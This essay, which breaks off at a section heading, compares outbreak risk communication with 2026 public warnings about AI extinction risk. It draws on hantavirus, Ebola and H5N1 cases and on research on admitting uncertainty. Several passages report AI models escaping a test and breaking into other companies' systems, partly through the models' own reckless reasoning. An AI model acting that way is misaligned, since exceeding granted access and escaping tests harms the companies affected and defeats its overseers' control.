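# Telling the public about uncertain AI dangers: lessons from outbreak risk communication

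## What is outbreak risk communication, and what does AI have in common with an outbreak?

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between the people who assess it and the people it may affect. In a disease outbreak, officials and scientists explain what they have found and how people can protect themselves. Members of the public tell officials what they fear, which rumours they have heard and which advice they cannot follow. The World Health Organization (WHO) considers this exchange part of the emergency response, and the International Health Regulations of 2005 require its member states to develop the capacity for it.

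Much of the vocabulary of risk communication comes from disputes over industrial pollution in the 1980s. Infectious disease became a central concern of the field after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a previously unknown respiratory infection. In both cases, the public needed advice before experts fully understood the threat. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) faced a harder version of this problem in September 2026, when several of them told the public that the technology might kill everyone.

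### Hazard, outrage and three jobs

The field's best-known formula is risk = hazard + outrage. Its inventor, the American consultant Peter Sandman, explained it again in *Risk=Hazard+Outrage* (2024), a lecture to public health students at the University of Minnesota. Risk professionals traditionally multiply how bad a harm would be by how likely it is, to get something like expected deaths per year. Sandman renamed that product "hazard". "Outrage" is his word for everything about a situation that upsets people, including fear and misery as well as anger. The plus sign doesn't mean literal addition, and when engineers objected to it, he rewrote the formula to make risk a function of hazard and outrage, each with its own influence.

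The theory depends on hazard and outrage being only weakly related. Across many risks, according to Sandman, the correlation between how much danger people are in and how upset they are is about 0.2. Squaring that figure shows that hazard accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in outrage. The correlation between outrage and the danger people think they are in is about 0.7, which accounts for roughly half the variation. Sandman holds that people think they are in danger because they are upset, more than the other way round. Once they feel endangered, they take precautions, demand them from government or put up with them. He cited no study for either correlation, and a correlation alone cannot show which way an influence runs. The figures are best taken as a long-serving consultant's summary of what he has seen.

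Sandman also lists twelve features that make a risk upsetting whatever its size. People mind a risk more when someone else imposes or controls it, and when it is industrial, exotic, memorable, dreaded or catastrophic. They also mind it more when it is unknowable, unfair or morally charged, and when they distrust the people in charge or get no response from them. An AI system that escapes its makers' control would have nearly all of these features, so on Sandman's account a warning about such a system should upset people easily, whether or not the warning is right.

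From hazard and outrage he derives three jobs. Where hazard is high and outrage low, the communicator has to rouse people who are too calm, which Sandman calls precaution advocacy. Apathetic people do not go looking for information, so messages must be short, repeated and above all interesting. Where outrage is high and hazard low, the job is outrage management, or calming people who are more upset than the danger warrants. Telling them to calm down tends to fail. Sandman's advice is to listen, admit past misconduct, apologise for it and share control. Where both are high, people are right to be upset, and crisis communication consists of confirming this, helping them bear it and guiding them towards precautions that work. (He adds a fourth activity, consultation with people who are interested and not especially worried, and thinks health agencies spend too much time on it because it is pleasant.)

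A single outbreak can call for all of these in turn. In the introduction to his *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* (2014), Sandman described the usual sequence. Before anything has happened, officials mostly try to rouse people. Once an outbreak looks imminent, they have to prepare the public for something that might be very bad while reminding people that it might turn out to be minor. During the outbreak, different audiences need different approaches at the same time. Afterwards, people get angry at officials for preparing too little if the disease was severe, or for hyping it if it was mild.

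The scheme is hard to apply to AI because a communicator has to estimate the hazard before choosing a job, and people who estimate it differently will choose opposite ones. In Sandman's example, a company that thinks its factory's emissions are harmless reassures the neighbours, while an activist group that thinks the emissions cause cancer alarms them. Both are doing what the theory recommends. Toxicologists can narrow that dispute with measurements, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance that humans will lose control of AI, so nobody can use the formula to tell whether the public is too calm about it or too upset.

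### What the CDC and WHO advise

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first issued its manual, Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication, in 2002. The manual has six core principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action, and show respect. Being first matters because people often keep preferring the source they heard first. Early in an outbreak, though, a quick statement is likely to contain mistakes, so being first conflicts with being right. The CDC manages this conflict by advising officials to say what they don't yet know and how they are trying to find out, which it counts as part of being right. Promoting action means giving anxious people something useful to do, which the CDC expects to restore some sense of control.

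The CDC and its academic collaborators drew these principles from past emergencies, psychological research on how people take in information under stress, and the experience of working communicators. The manual summarizes professional experience, with research in support, and does not rate the strength of the evidence for each principle.

WHO's older manuals had a similar basis. For *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017), the agency took a more systematic approach. It commissioned reviews of the research on twelve questions and a search of "grey literature", the reports that agencies and charities publish outside academic journals. A panel of experts weighed the results, used anonymous keypads to gauge members' views quickly, and settled each recommendation by consensus.

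The resulting advice on messages is that officials should state openly what is known and unknown at the time. They should work with people the community already trusts and tie their messages to services people can reach. They should avoid technical explanations of risk, make sure consistent messages come early and from different sources, and promote specific steps people can realistically take. The last item concerns efficacy, psychologists' term for a person's belief that a protective step works and that they can take it.

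WHO rated all of these recommendations "strong" and the evidence for each "moderate". "Strong" means that the panel, after considering benefits, harms, cost and fairness, thought the advice should apply in all settings. It doesn't describe the quality of the research, so a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. For example, the panel strongly recommended a permanent budget for risk communication on evidence of very low quality, because reports from recent crises described what happened when the money was missing. The reviewers found no evidence on which tools best show whether a message is working. On community involvement, they found 31 documents that described enlisting local leaders and 26 that described tailoring the response to particular groups, but no formal assessment of whether any method succeeded.

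Sandman would object to WHO's advice that different sources be consistent, or at least to a careless reading of it, because he regards faked consensus as one of the worst habits of public health. An agency can satisfy both Sandman and WHO when the experts agree. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their technology is, so to be consistent without faking consensus, they would all have to acknowledge the disagreement.

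### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence behind claims about warnings varies widely in strength. The strongest comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and then compare what the groups believe or intend to do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message. These experiments tend to be artificial, though. The outbreak may be invented, the reading takes only a few minutes, and people who say they will wear a mask may not do so.

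Surveys rank next. They can cover whole countries during a real emergency and show, for example, that people who trust their government follow its advice more often. But they cannot easily show that trust is the reason, because a person's politics or past dealings with the authorities may explain both.

Reviews after the event come third. Investigators interview those involved, read the press releases and reconstruct what went wrong. They can study real fear and real behaviour, which no laboratory can supply, but they can seldom compare what happened with what would have happened had officials spoken differently, and they write already knowing how the event turned out. Practitioners' judgement comes last. It draws on many cases and often covers decisions that nobody has tested, but consultants remember selectively, and their livelihoods may depend on the theory.

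The order holds when other things are equal. A dozen reviews of separate outbreaks can outweigh one small experiment with students if the reviews reach the same conclusion. The WHO reviewers similarly sorted studies into comparisons between groups, descriptive surveys, qualitative research and case studies, and rated confidence in the findings of each from very low to high.

Top-quality evidence on communicating in health emergencies is scarce. *Strengthening the relationship between community resilience and health emergency communication* reviewed 86 articles and gave one the top grade of A, 30 a B, 40 a C and 15 a D. *Integrating emergency risk communication (ERC) into the public health system response*, one of the reviews behind WHO's guideline, partly attributes governments' difficulty in emergencies to a lack of evidence on how best to communicate.

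### The four diseases

Hantaviruses live in rodents, and people catch them mostly by breathing in dust that contains the animals' urine, droppings or saliva. In the Americas, infection can cause a lung disease that kills more than a third of patients. Two outbreaks are relevant here. In 1993, healthy young adults in the south-western United States began dying of an illness that doctors could not identify. In 2018 and 2019, the Andes strain spread from person to person in Epuyén, Argentina, and killed 11 of 34 patients.

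**H5N1 bird flu** is an influenza virus that spreads among birds and, since 2024, among American dairy cattle. People catch it mainly from animals and very rarely from one another. About half of the nearly one thousand people with confirmed infections since 2003 have died, though the share would be lower if untested mild cases were counted. In April 2024, Sandman recalled that many experts in December 2004 had thought a catastrophic pandemic might be close, but it had still not come.

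People catch Ebola through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill with it or has died of it, and on average about half of patients die. The West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. A few cases in the United States in the autumn of 2014 caused alarm far out of proportion to their number.

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, spreads through close physical contact, including sex. The strain that circulated worldwide in 2022, mostly among men who have sex with men, kills well under 1% of patients. A more dangerous strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024. WHO declared an international emergency both times.

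H5N1 comes nearest to the case of AI, because what people chiefly fear from it has never happened.

### September 2026

Anthropic is an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. One of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at the rival lab OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He attributed this belief to developers as a group and gave no probability. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with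 our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who had stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade." Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A second team leader, Samuel Marks, added that extinction could come within a few years and that senior employees generally worried more than junior ones.

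Hubinger also qualified his warning, writing, "I think the risk from present models is low," according to NDTV. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, both writing for Fortune, reported his estimate but left out his view that present models pose a low risk.

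Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Forlini put the figure above 150 million on 10 September. She thought the public had become more willing to listen. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic had reported similar break-ins by its own models. Worry about jobs and data centres was also rising.

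Some critics called the warnings a sales pitch from companies about to go public. Coxon separately accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and favoured a lawful way for companies to coordinate the pace at which they release powerful models, as City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence.

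### Likenesses

Warnings about outbreaks and about AI both begin with a knowledge gap, which is uncertainty because something has not been found out. In 1993, doctors in the American south-west did not know what was killing their patients, and researchers today do not know how an AI system much more capable than current ones would behave. Laboratory scientists needed only weeks to trace the 1993 deaths to a hantavirus that deer mice carry, but nobody can say when researchers will know how a superintelligence would behave. Expert disagreement, in which competent people contradict one another, adds to the uncertainty.

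In both cases, the threat may also grow while people wait for better information. An epidemic that doubles every week is 16 times larger after four weeks. Hubinger fears a similar acceleration from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI would speed up the development of the next. Epidemiologists can measure how fast infections are rising, but a runaway cycle in AI is still a forecast, even if self-improvement is already coming faster than Hubinger's company had expected, as NDTV quoted him saying.

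The public depends on experts in both outbreaks and AI, because people can't see a virus or judge an unreleased model at home. The dependence is greater for AI, because many laboratories can examine the same virus, whereas a company decides who may examine its model before release. City AM noted a report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had no pre-release access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

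### Differences

During an outbreak, officials can publish how many people fell ill, died or recovered, and publicly revise their estimates each week. No such counts exist for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The break-ins of summer 2026 are the closest equivalent to early cases. A person with H5N1 indisputably has the disease whose spread officials fear, but experts disagree about what kind of problem the break-ins represent. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits classed them as security incidents, for which better security practice may be the more attainable remedy. Anthropic first attributed its three incidents mainly to faulty operations, but after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own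 biased reasoning and recklessness.

There is also no past AI catastrophe to learn from, whereas influenza forecasters can draw on the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which ranged from catastrophic to mild. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's figure because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Nolan cited a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Those answers show that Hubinger's estimate of one in ten is not unusual among his peers, but they are weak evidence that his peers are right.

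AI also differs from an outbreak in who gives the warning. Health agencies that warn about Ebola did not create it, but the September warnings came from people whose employer builds the technology they fear. Axios compared the situation to a head of safety at Boeing announcing before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. In Sandman's factory example, the company reassures the public and outsiders raise the alarm. At Anthropic, senior staff raised the alarm while the company's spokesperson pointed to its safeguards, so within a week the public heard both "watch out" and something close to "calm down" from the same company.

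The last difference matters most for the official advice. Someone who hears about hantavirus can air out a shed and wet the droppings before cleaning. People at risk of mpox can get vaccinated, and families in an Ebola epidemic can leave burials to trained teams. The CDC and WHO both build their guidance on steps like these. After Coxon's post, a friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini found no answer in the post, because Coxon was appealing mainly to other AI researchers. Some people on social media suggested calling legislators. Sandman's account allows for that, since the people he wants to rouse may demand or tolerate government precautions as well as take their own. But most of the protective steps in the CDC and WHO advice are ones a household can take without waiting for a legislature.

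## Why can a reassuring message do harm?

False reassurance means telling people that they are safer, or that officials are more certain, than the evidence supports. An official can therefore be right about a danger and still mislead people about how much anyone knows. Several officials did this in May 2026, when the Andes strain of hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship. The same strain had killed 11 people in Epuyén seven years earlier.

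### The outbreak on the Hondius

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged expedition ship, left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April. The first patient fell ill two days later and died on 11 April, according to the timeline in *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* (van den Berg, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The patient's partner left the ship at Saint Helena, flew to Johannesburg on 25 April and died the next day. British and Dutch authorities reported a cluster of severe respiratory illness to WHO on 2 May, and a laboratory in South Africa confirmed Andes virus on 5 May.

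On 6 May, WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) put the risk to the general population in their lowest category. Both added more cases were possible, because the virus can take up to 42 days to cause symptoms and the passengers had shared enclosed spaces. The ship reached Tenerife on 10 May, and most of the people aboard flew home to quarantine. Five of them tested positive between 11 and 25 May. On 2 July, WHO (2026) announced that the outbreak no longer posed a public health risk. Thirteen people, all of whom had travelled on the ship, had caught the virus, and three of them had died.

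### "The control is effective"

During the first full week of May, Nyka Alexander, who manages WHO's communication on health emergencies, told Sky News that WHO had seen no new hantavirus transmission. Now that the cruise ship had brought in precautions, she said, "the control is effective". Goodman's CNN report of 12 May, *Hantavirus is not Covid-19, but ‘calm-mongering’ risks triggering post-Covid anxiety*, quoted both her remark and an objection from David Berger, an Australian physician who had once worked as a ship's doctor for the same cruise operator. Berger said that any control measure looks effective in the first few days of a hantavirus outbreak because infected people take so long to fall ill.

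He was right. Symptoms usually take two to four weeks to appear. Suppose the measures had failed completely and passengers had gone on infecting one another every day. Nearly all the newly infected would still have felt well five days later, so the ship would have looked much the same as if the measures had worked. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes the point exact. To update the odds that the measures work, one multiplies them by a ratio: the chance of seeing a quiet week if they work, divided by the chance of seeing one if they don't. Here both chances were close to one, so the ratio was too, and a quiet week left the odds almost where they had been. (Berger put the incubation period at up to six to eight weeks, which is longer than the six-week maximum most investigators report, but his argument holds for the shorter figure.)

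A week with many new cases would have been equally weak evidence about whether the controls were working. The five people who tested positive after Alexander's interview had all left the ship by 11 May, and investigators think that nearly everyone after the first patient caught the virus aboard. Those five may have caught it before the controls began, so their illnesses don't show that the controls failed. The last of them developed symptoms on 31 May, three weeks after the ship docked. WHO could say on 2 July that it had interrupted transmission because by then every contact had completed 42 days of follow-up. Its written assessment of 6 May had mentioned the long incubation period, but the television interview left out that caveat.

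Berger and others called this kind of statement "calm-mongering", by analogy with fearmongering. The word implies that the speaker is trying to manage people's feelings instead of informing them, which outsiders can rarely verify. "False reassurance" is safer because it describes the statement and leaves the motive open.

Other statements also left no room for surprise. On 8 May, UN Geneva's *Wider hantavirus outbreak risk absolutely low* (2026) used the word "absolutely", which is not in WHO's risk categories. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said on 11 May, "We have this under control, and we're not worried about it." The next day, *Five things to know about hantavirus from a Stanford Medicine expert* (Williams, 2026) reported the view of Jorge Salinas, who directs infection prevention at Stanford's hospitals, that hantavirus was "unable to cause a global pandemic". By contrast,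 WHO said in July that nobody had observed a large outbreak spreading between people, which left open the possibility that one could occur. Experts were still disputing how easily the virus spreads between people, and Jeanne Marrazzo, who heads the Infectious Diseases Society of America, had warned on 7 May that what they knew "might change tomorrow".

### "Mildly PCR positive"

Late on 10 May, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that an American on the flight home had "tested mildly PCR positive for the Andes virus". A PCR test repeatedly copies any viral genetic material in a sample until there is enough to detect. "Mildly" probably meant that the sample turned positive only after many rounds of copying because it held very little virus, but few readers could have guessed that. Krutika Kuppalli, an infectious disease specialist who has worked for WHO, asked whether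 the passenger had symptoms, whether the case was confirmed or suspected, and which test the laboratory had used.

The critics took the phrase for an attempt to play down a real infection. Jeremy Faust, an emergency physician in Boston, wrote of the passenger, "They have it." In *The first potential US case of Andes hantavirus* (2026), published in his newsletter, Inside Medicine, he reasoned that a false positive was unlikely because someone who has just left a ship with a known cluster of cases is about as likely as anyone to be infected. His reasoning was sensible, but his conclusion was wrong. ABC News' *Hantavirus live updates* (2026) reported on 15 May that further tests had come back negative and that a doctor at the Nebraska biocontainment unit said the first result was most likely a false positive. Faust had told his readers about the negative result on 14 May and explained why he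 had believed the first one.

HHS had described doubt about a test result as though it were a degree of illness. The day after the announcement, Brendan Jackson of the CDC explained more clearly that the passenger had taken two tests before landing, one positive and one negative, and that doctors would test again. If HHS had begun with that explanation, it would have alarmed fewer people than the word "positive" did, annoyed fewer than "mildly" did, and still been true a week later.

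### Sandman's two remedies

When Goodman asked for an interview, Sandman replied with two emails, on 7 and 10 May, before anyone knew how the outbreak would end. He published them in *Hantavirus Uncertainty in the Wake of COVID* (Sandman, 2026). He first advised officials to acknowledge that the fear was reasonable before responding to it. They should say that of course this feels like the start of COVID, and mention some of the similarities, such as people dying of a virus they had never heard of, experts telling everyone not to worry, and a ship that no port wanted. They should also agree that people are wise to be a little sceptical of official reassurance. Only then, in his phrase, have they earned the right to explain why they expect a different outcome.

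He also wanted a "verbal asterisk" on every reassuring message. For example, he suggested starting with "We don't know as much about hantaviruses as we wish we did," then saying that a surprising new mutation was possible though unlikely, and that officials were still checking whether only people from the ship and their close contacts had reason to worry. Kennedy could have added this caveat without removing anything from his message.

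Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, nearly followed the first remedy but not the second. Reuters' *Hantavirus outbreak tests post-COVID health communications playbook* (2026) describes his open letter to the people of Tenerife, an unusual step for someone in that post. He addressed the comparison that frightened them, writing that "this is not another COVID", and added that he had said "unequivocally" that the current risk was low. Sandman would have kept the letter but removed "unequivocally", because he thinks that after COVID credibility "depends less on projecting confidence than on acknowledging uncertainty". This was his judgement, and he cited no data for it, but several experiments have since tested whether admitting doubt makes people trust a speaker less.

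Officials' actions already showed the doubt. Sandman wrote that they told the public there was nothing to worry about while sending "moonsuited" experts to meet the ship and flying apparently healthy passengers to a special quarantine hospital. He called these double messages. On 9 May the ECDC classed nearly everyone still aboard as a high-risk contact who should quarantine for six weeks. Health authorities eventually followed about 650 people in 33 countries. Laura Millán, a resident of Tenerife, watched Tedros and Spanish officials arrive and told Reuters that "this isn't just the flu – otherwise all these people wouldn't be coming", though she said she understood why they had come.

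The words and the precautions were consistent. The ECDC and WHO judged that the virus was unlikely to spread further because health workers were finding, isolating and testing contacts so quickly. The risk to the public was therefore low partly because the precautions were severe. Few public statements made that connection. HHS said that the two passengers of concern flew in biocontainment units "out of an abundance of caution", according to CBS News' *American returning to U.S. from hantavirus cruise ship tests "mildly" positive*. That phrase gives no reason for the caution. Sandman would have officials say that they are doing more than they think necessary, because experts underreacted to COVID and might be wrong again.

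### Does a good outcome vindicate the message?

The officials turned out to be right. Only people who had been aboard the ship caught the virus. Naqvi, Choi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel* that all 88 American contacts, including those who had shared a flight with the dying passenger, finished monitoring without becoming infected.

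Officials also had good reasons to sound calm. People online were worrying about lockdowns and recommending ivermectin, a drug for parasites, with no evidence that it worked against hantavirus. Most people were asking whether this would be another COVID, and the correct answer was no. Gianfranco Spiteri, who leads the ECDC's emergency work, told Reuters that some people accused his agency of overdoing it and others of doing too little. Gabby Stern, a former head of communications at WHO, saw definite improvement since COVID, especially in how quickly agencies shared what they knew.

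A single good outcome is weak evidence that an official's confidence was justified. Suppose one official puts the chance of wider spread at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. Containment is only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second, so one contained outbreak does little to show which official was right. To tell them apart, we would have to watch many similar outbreaks and count how often each kind of forecast came true. This is a test of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An official who always promised success would be right in most of those outbreaks and badly wrong in one. Naqvi and colleagues made a similar point about their own findings when they warned readers not to take the absence of infections among American contacts as evidence that there had been no risk.

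The defence also works better for some statements than for others. "This is not another COVID" was a forecast based on decades of experience with the virus, and it came true. "The control is effective" was a claim about what the evidence already showed, but there was no such evidence in the first week of May, and later events could not change that.

### Did the messages change how worried people were?

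Psychologists at the Medical University of Vienna surveyed 836 adults in German-speaking countries online from late May to early June. Average concern was low, although 45 per cent came across the subject several times a week or daily and about six in ten had looked for information. The more respondents felt that the communication stressed risk, the more worried they were. According to the Medical University of Vienna's *Study highlights the particular importance of science communication for risk perception* (2026), this link was about three times as strong for communication by scientists as for journalists' reports. Respondents trusted scientists most.

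The announcement gives the ratio but not the two correlations behind it. The same ratio could come from correlations of 0.1 and 0.3, which would account for 1 and 9 per cent of the differences in worry, or from 0.2 and 0.6, which would account for 4 and 36 per cent. Julia Holzer, who leads the research group, concluded that scientists shape how people assess a risk. The summary on the institute's website, LBI SOAP's *Survey on media coverage and perceptions of risk related to the hantavirus* (2026), describes the finding more cautiously, as an association.

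That association could arise even if scientists had frightened nobody. The researchers asked how people perceived the messages, and a worried reader may notice and remember the alarming half of a balanced interview. Worried people may also seek out scientists who talk about worst cases. Or a third factor may affect both answers. Respondents who had suffered more during COVID, or who felt worse at the time of the survey, reported more anxiety and tended to find scientists and journalists more trustworthy. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read different messages. Even then, an experiment that varied only how much a message stressed risk would not show what happens when a reassurance turns out to be wrong.

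The low average also can't be generalised to the wider public, because the sample was not representative. In Leger's *The Hantavirus Concern Gap* (2026), 38 per cent of Canadians who had heard of the virus were concerned, rising to 52 per cent among those aged 18 to 34. A poll reported in KSL's *Utahns concerned about hantavirus outbreak* found six in ten Utah residents at least somewhat concerned. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so the figures can't show which of the three places was most concerned. American opinion of the CDC can't settle the matter either, because it had fallen sharply before the ship's outbreak came to light. SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reported that 50 per cent of adults trusted the agency's health recommendations in March 2026, down from 77 per cent a year earlier.

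### Dallas, 2014

In an earlier American case, events contradicted the reassurance. On 30 September 2014, doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia. The hospital's emergency room had sent him home four days earlier. At a news conference on the day of the diagnosis, Tom Frieden, then director of the CDC, spoke three times of stopping Ebola "in its tracks". On 2 October he said that "essentially any hospital in the country can safely take care of Ebola", though he added that hospitals would need rigorous training and materials. The consumer group Public Citizen later held the remark against him. Duncan died on 8 October. Within days, two nurses who had cared for him tested positive, and one of them had taken a commercial flight that the CDC had cleared.

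Sandman and Lanard (2014), in *When the next shoe drops*, described two ways in which such reassurance backfires. Some listeners sense at once that officials are trying to manage them, and become more alarmed. Others believe the message until something disproves it, and then feel betrayed. Both groups start to devise their own precautions, because officials who say that everything is under control when it plainly isn't have given them no reason to wait for advice. Sandman and Lanard therefore advise officials to err on the side of alarm. They concede that this can bring accusations of hype, as the CDC did with its worst-case estimate of up to 1.4 million West African Ebola cases by January 2015, but they think the public forgives exaggeration more easily than false comfort.

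Frieden believed what he said, and that made the harm worse. The CDC's rules matched his confidence. The agency had assumed that ordinary hospitals could manage with familiar equipment, and it treated health workers in the recommended protective gear as having had "no known exposure", even after they had nursed very sick patients. Sandman (2014), in *Ebola in the U.S. (So Far)*, thought the first assumption might have led to the nurses' infections. Many clinicians had doubted it. A CDC call for clinicians on 5 August ended with more than 90 questions still waiting, and nurses in Las Vegas staged a "die-in" on 24 September to protest that the country was not ready. Officials who say they know how to stop a disease have less reason to listen to people who doubt it. After the nurses fell ill, the CDC called for better training and equipment, designated specialised hospitals, and monitored exposed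 workers much more closely.

Sandman and Lanard gave part of this advice before either nurse tested positive, so that part was not hindsight. In a 3 October email to a Reuters journalist, published in *Ebola Risk Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2014), they urged officials to "let us watch you flail". Jeff Koplan, who ran the CDC during the 2001 anthrax attacks, had taken a similar approach when he warned that officials would learn things in the coming weeks that they would wish they had known at the start. Such a warning has little downside when officials give it, and it leads the public to expect later changes of policy.

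Polls from that October support part of this account. KFF's *Update On Public Confidence In U.S. Health Institutions To Deal With Ebola* found that 73 per cent of Americans were confident in the CDC between 8 and 14 October, and that the share had fallen by 17 to 19 October, after the news of the second nurse and her flight. *Public confidence in CDC nosedives, poll finds*, by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, reported that 37 per cent thought the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, down from 60 per cent in May 2013. Frieden had told the public that almost any hospital could care for Ebola patients, but by the end of the month only 29 per cent believed that staff at their local hospitals had adequate training for Ebola, according to ABC News/Washington Post's *Ebola Worries Ease a Bit Despite Preparedness Concerns* (2014).

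But the polls don't show whether people lost confidence because of the reassuring message or because of the CDC's mistakes. People might have lost confidence in the CDC for letting an exposed nurse board an airliner, regardless of what its director had said two weeks before. Party loyalty played some part too, since 49 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans rated the CDC well. The fall was also partly temporary, as Gallup found the CDC's rating 13 points higher in November than in October.

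The polls seem to conflict with the claim that over-reassurance makes people more afraid. The Washington Times (2014) reported a Gallup poll in which confidence in the federal government's handling of Ebola fell from 61 to 52 per cent in two weeks, while people grew no more worried about catching it themselves. Sandman doubted that the episode had seriously damaged the credibility of public health, though he thought it should have. The evidence from Dallas that false reassurance encouraged bad preparation is fairly good. The evidence that it reduced trust in officials is weaker, and the evidence that it frightened anyone is weakest.

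### Reassurance from an AI lab

Anthropic replied to Coxon that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. This was a comparison with competitors, not a promise of safety like Kennedy's "under control". But someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone wants to know whether any company's safeguards are strong enough. In September 2014, even the best-prepared hospital in Texas might not have been ready for Ebola.

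Anthropic could have included the missing caveat, because Hubinger, one of its employees, had admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Instead, the public heard the doubt from an employee and the reassurance from the company, and had to put them together. Anthropic's support for coordinating the pace of releases partly connected the two, since a firm that thought its safeguards sufficient would have little need for coordination. But readers still had to infer the worry from the precaution, as they do with "an abundance of caution". Anthropic was also unusually well placed to acknowledge that the fear was reasonable, because several of its senior staff had just said they shared it.

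Anthropic first attributed its models' break-ins to faulty operations, an explanation that resembles Alexander's interview more closely. It was comforting because a company can fix its procedures faster than it can change how a model reasons. Anthropic revised the explanation after finding a fourth incident, and it was right to do so publicly. But a firm that is still looking for incidents can't be confident about what caused them, so its first explanation should warn that it may find more and change the explanation as a result.

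Hubinger's own reassurance, "I think the risk from present models is low," does better. "I think" marks it as a judgement, "present" limits its scope, and he gave it alongside an estimate of more than 10 per cent for the coming decade. ECDC and WHO did much the same in their assessment of 6 May, calling the risk low while stating what might still go wrong. Both messages were also repeated incompletely, with the caveat missing from WHO's interview and the reassurance missing from Fortune's reports.

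Even a careful statement of that kind is harder to check for AI than for a virus. Everyone on the Hondius response knew that 42 days without a new case would be evidence that the outbreak was over, and roughly when that period would end. Nobody has established a comparable waiting period for an AI model. Six months of good behaviour after release is some evidence that the model is safe, but very little evidence about the safety of any successors it might help to build.

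## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Sandman wants officials to volunteer their doubts. Many hesitate because they expect the public to take "we don't know" as a sign of incompetence. Scientists, doctors and journalists share that fear, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues note in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Psychologists have tested it in dozens of experiments, and in most of them people trusted a speaker who admitted doubt about as much as one who didn't, though some ways of admitting it reduce trust slightly. Nearly all of the experiments lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about doubts that last for years.

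These experiments deal with two kinds of uncertainty. One is a gap in knowledge, such as whether a new virus spreads between people. The other is numeric, a range or margin around an estimate, as in "17 per cent, and somewhere between 10 and 34". Audiences often react worse to disagreement among experts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a commentary by two behavioural scientists in the Canadian government, treats such disagreement as a separate type.

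An admission of uncertainty could lower trust on the day an official makes it and still help a month later, when the first estimate turns out to be wrong. Researchers also ask separately about trust in the figure and trust in the people who produced it. Someone can sensibly put less weight on a rough estimate while thinking better of the statistician who admitted that it was rough.

### The average effect

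In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experimental studies that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no effect, and the pooled result was the same when the team included only the seven studies without serious methodological flaws.

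Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, drew on 43 articles and found that admitting a knowledge gap slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. At 0.09, a random person who saw the gap admitted would rate credibility higher than a random person who didn't about 52 to 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

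An average near zero could mean that admitting uncertainty does nothing, or that it helps in some settings and hurts in others. In some of the pooled studies, the control group's speaker claims to be certain, while in others the speaker gives a figure without saying how reliable it is. Most of the speakers were invented, so participants had no history with them.

### Ranges and bare statements of doubt

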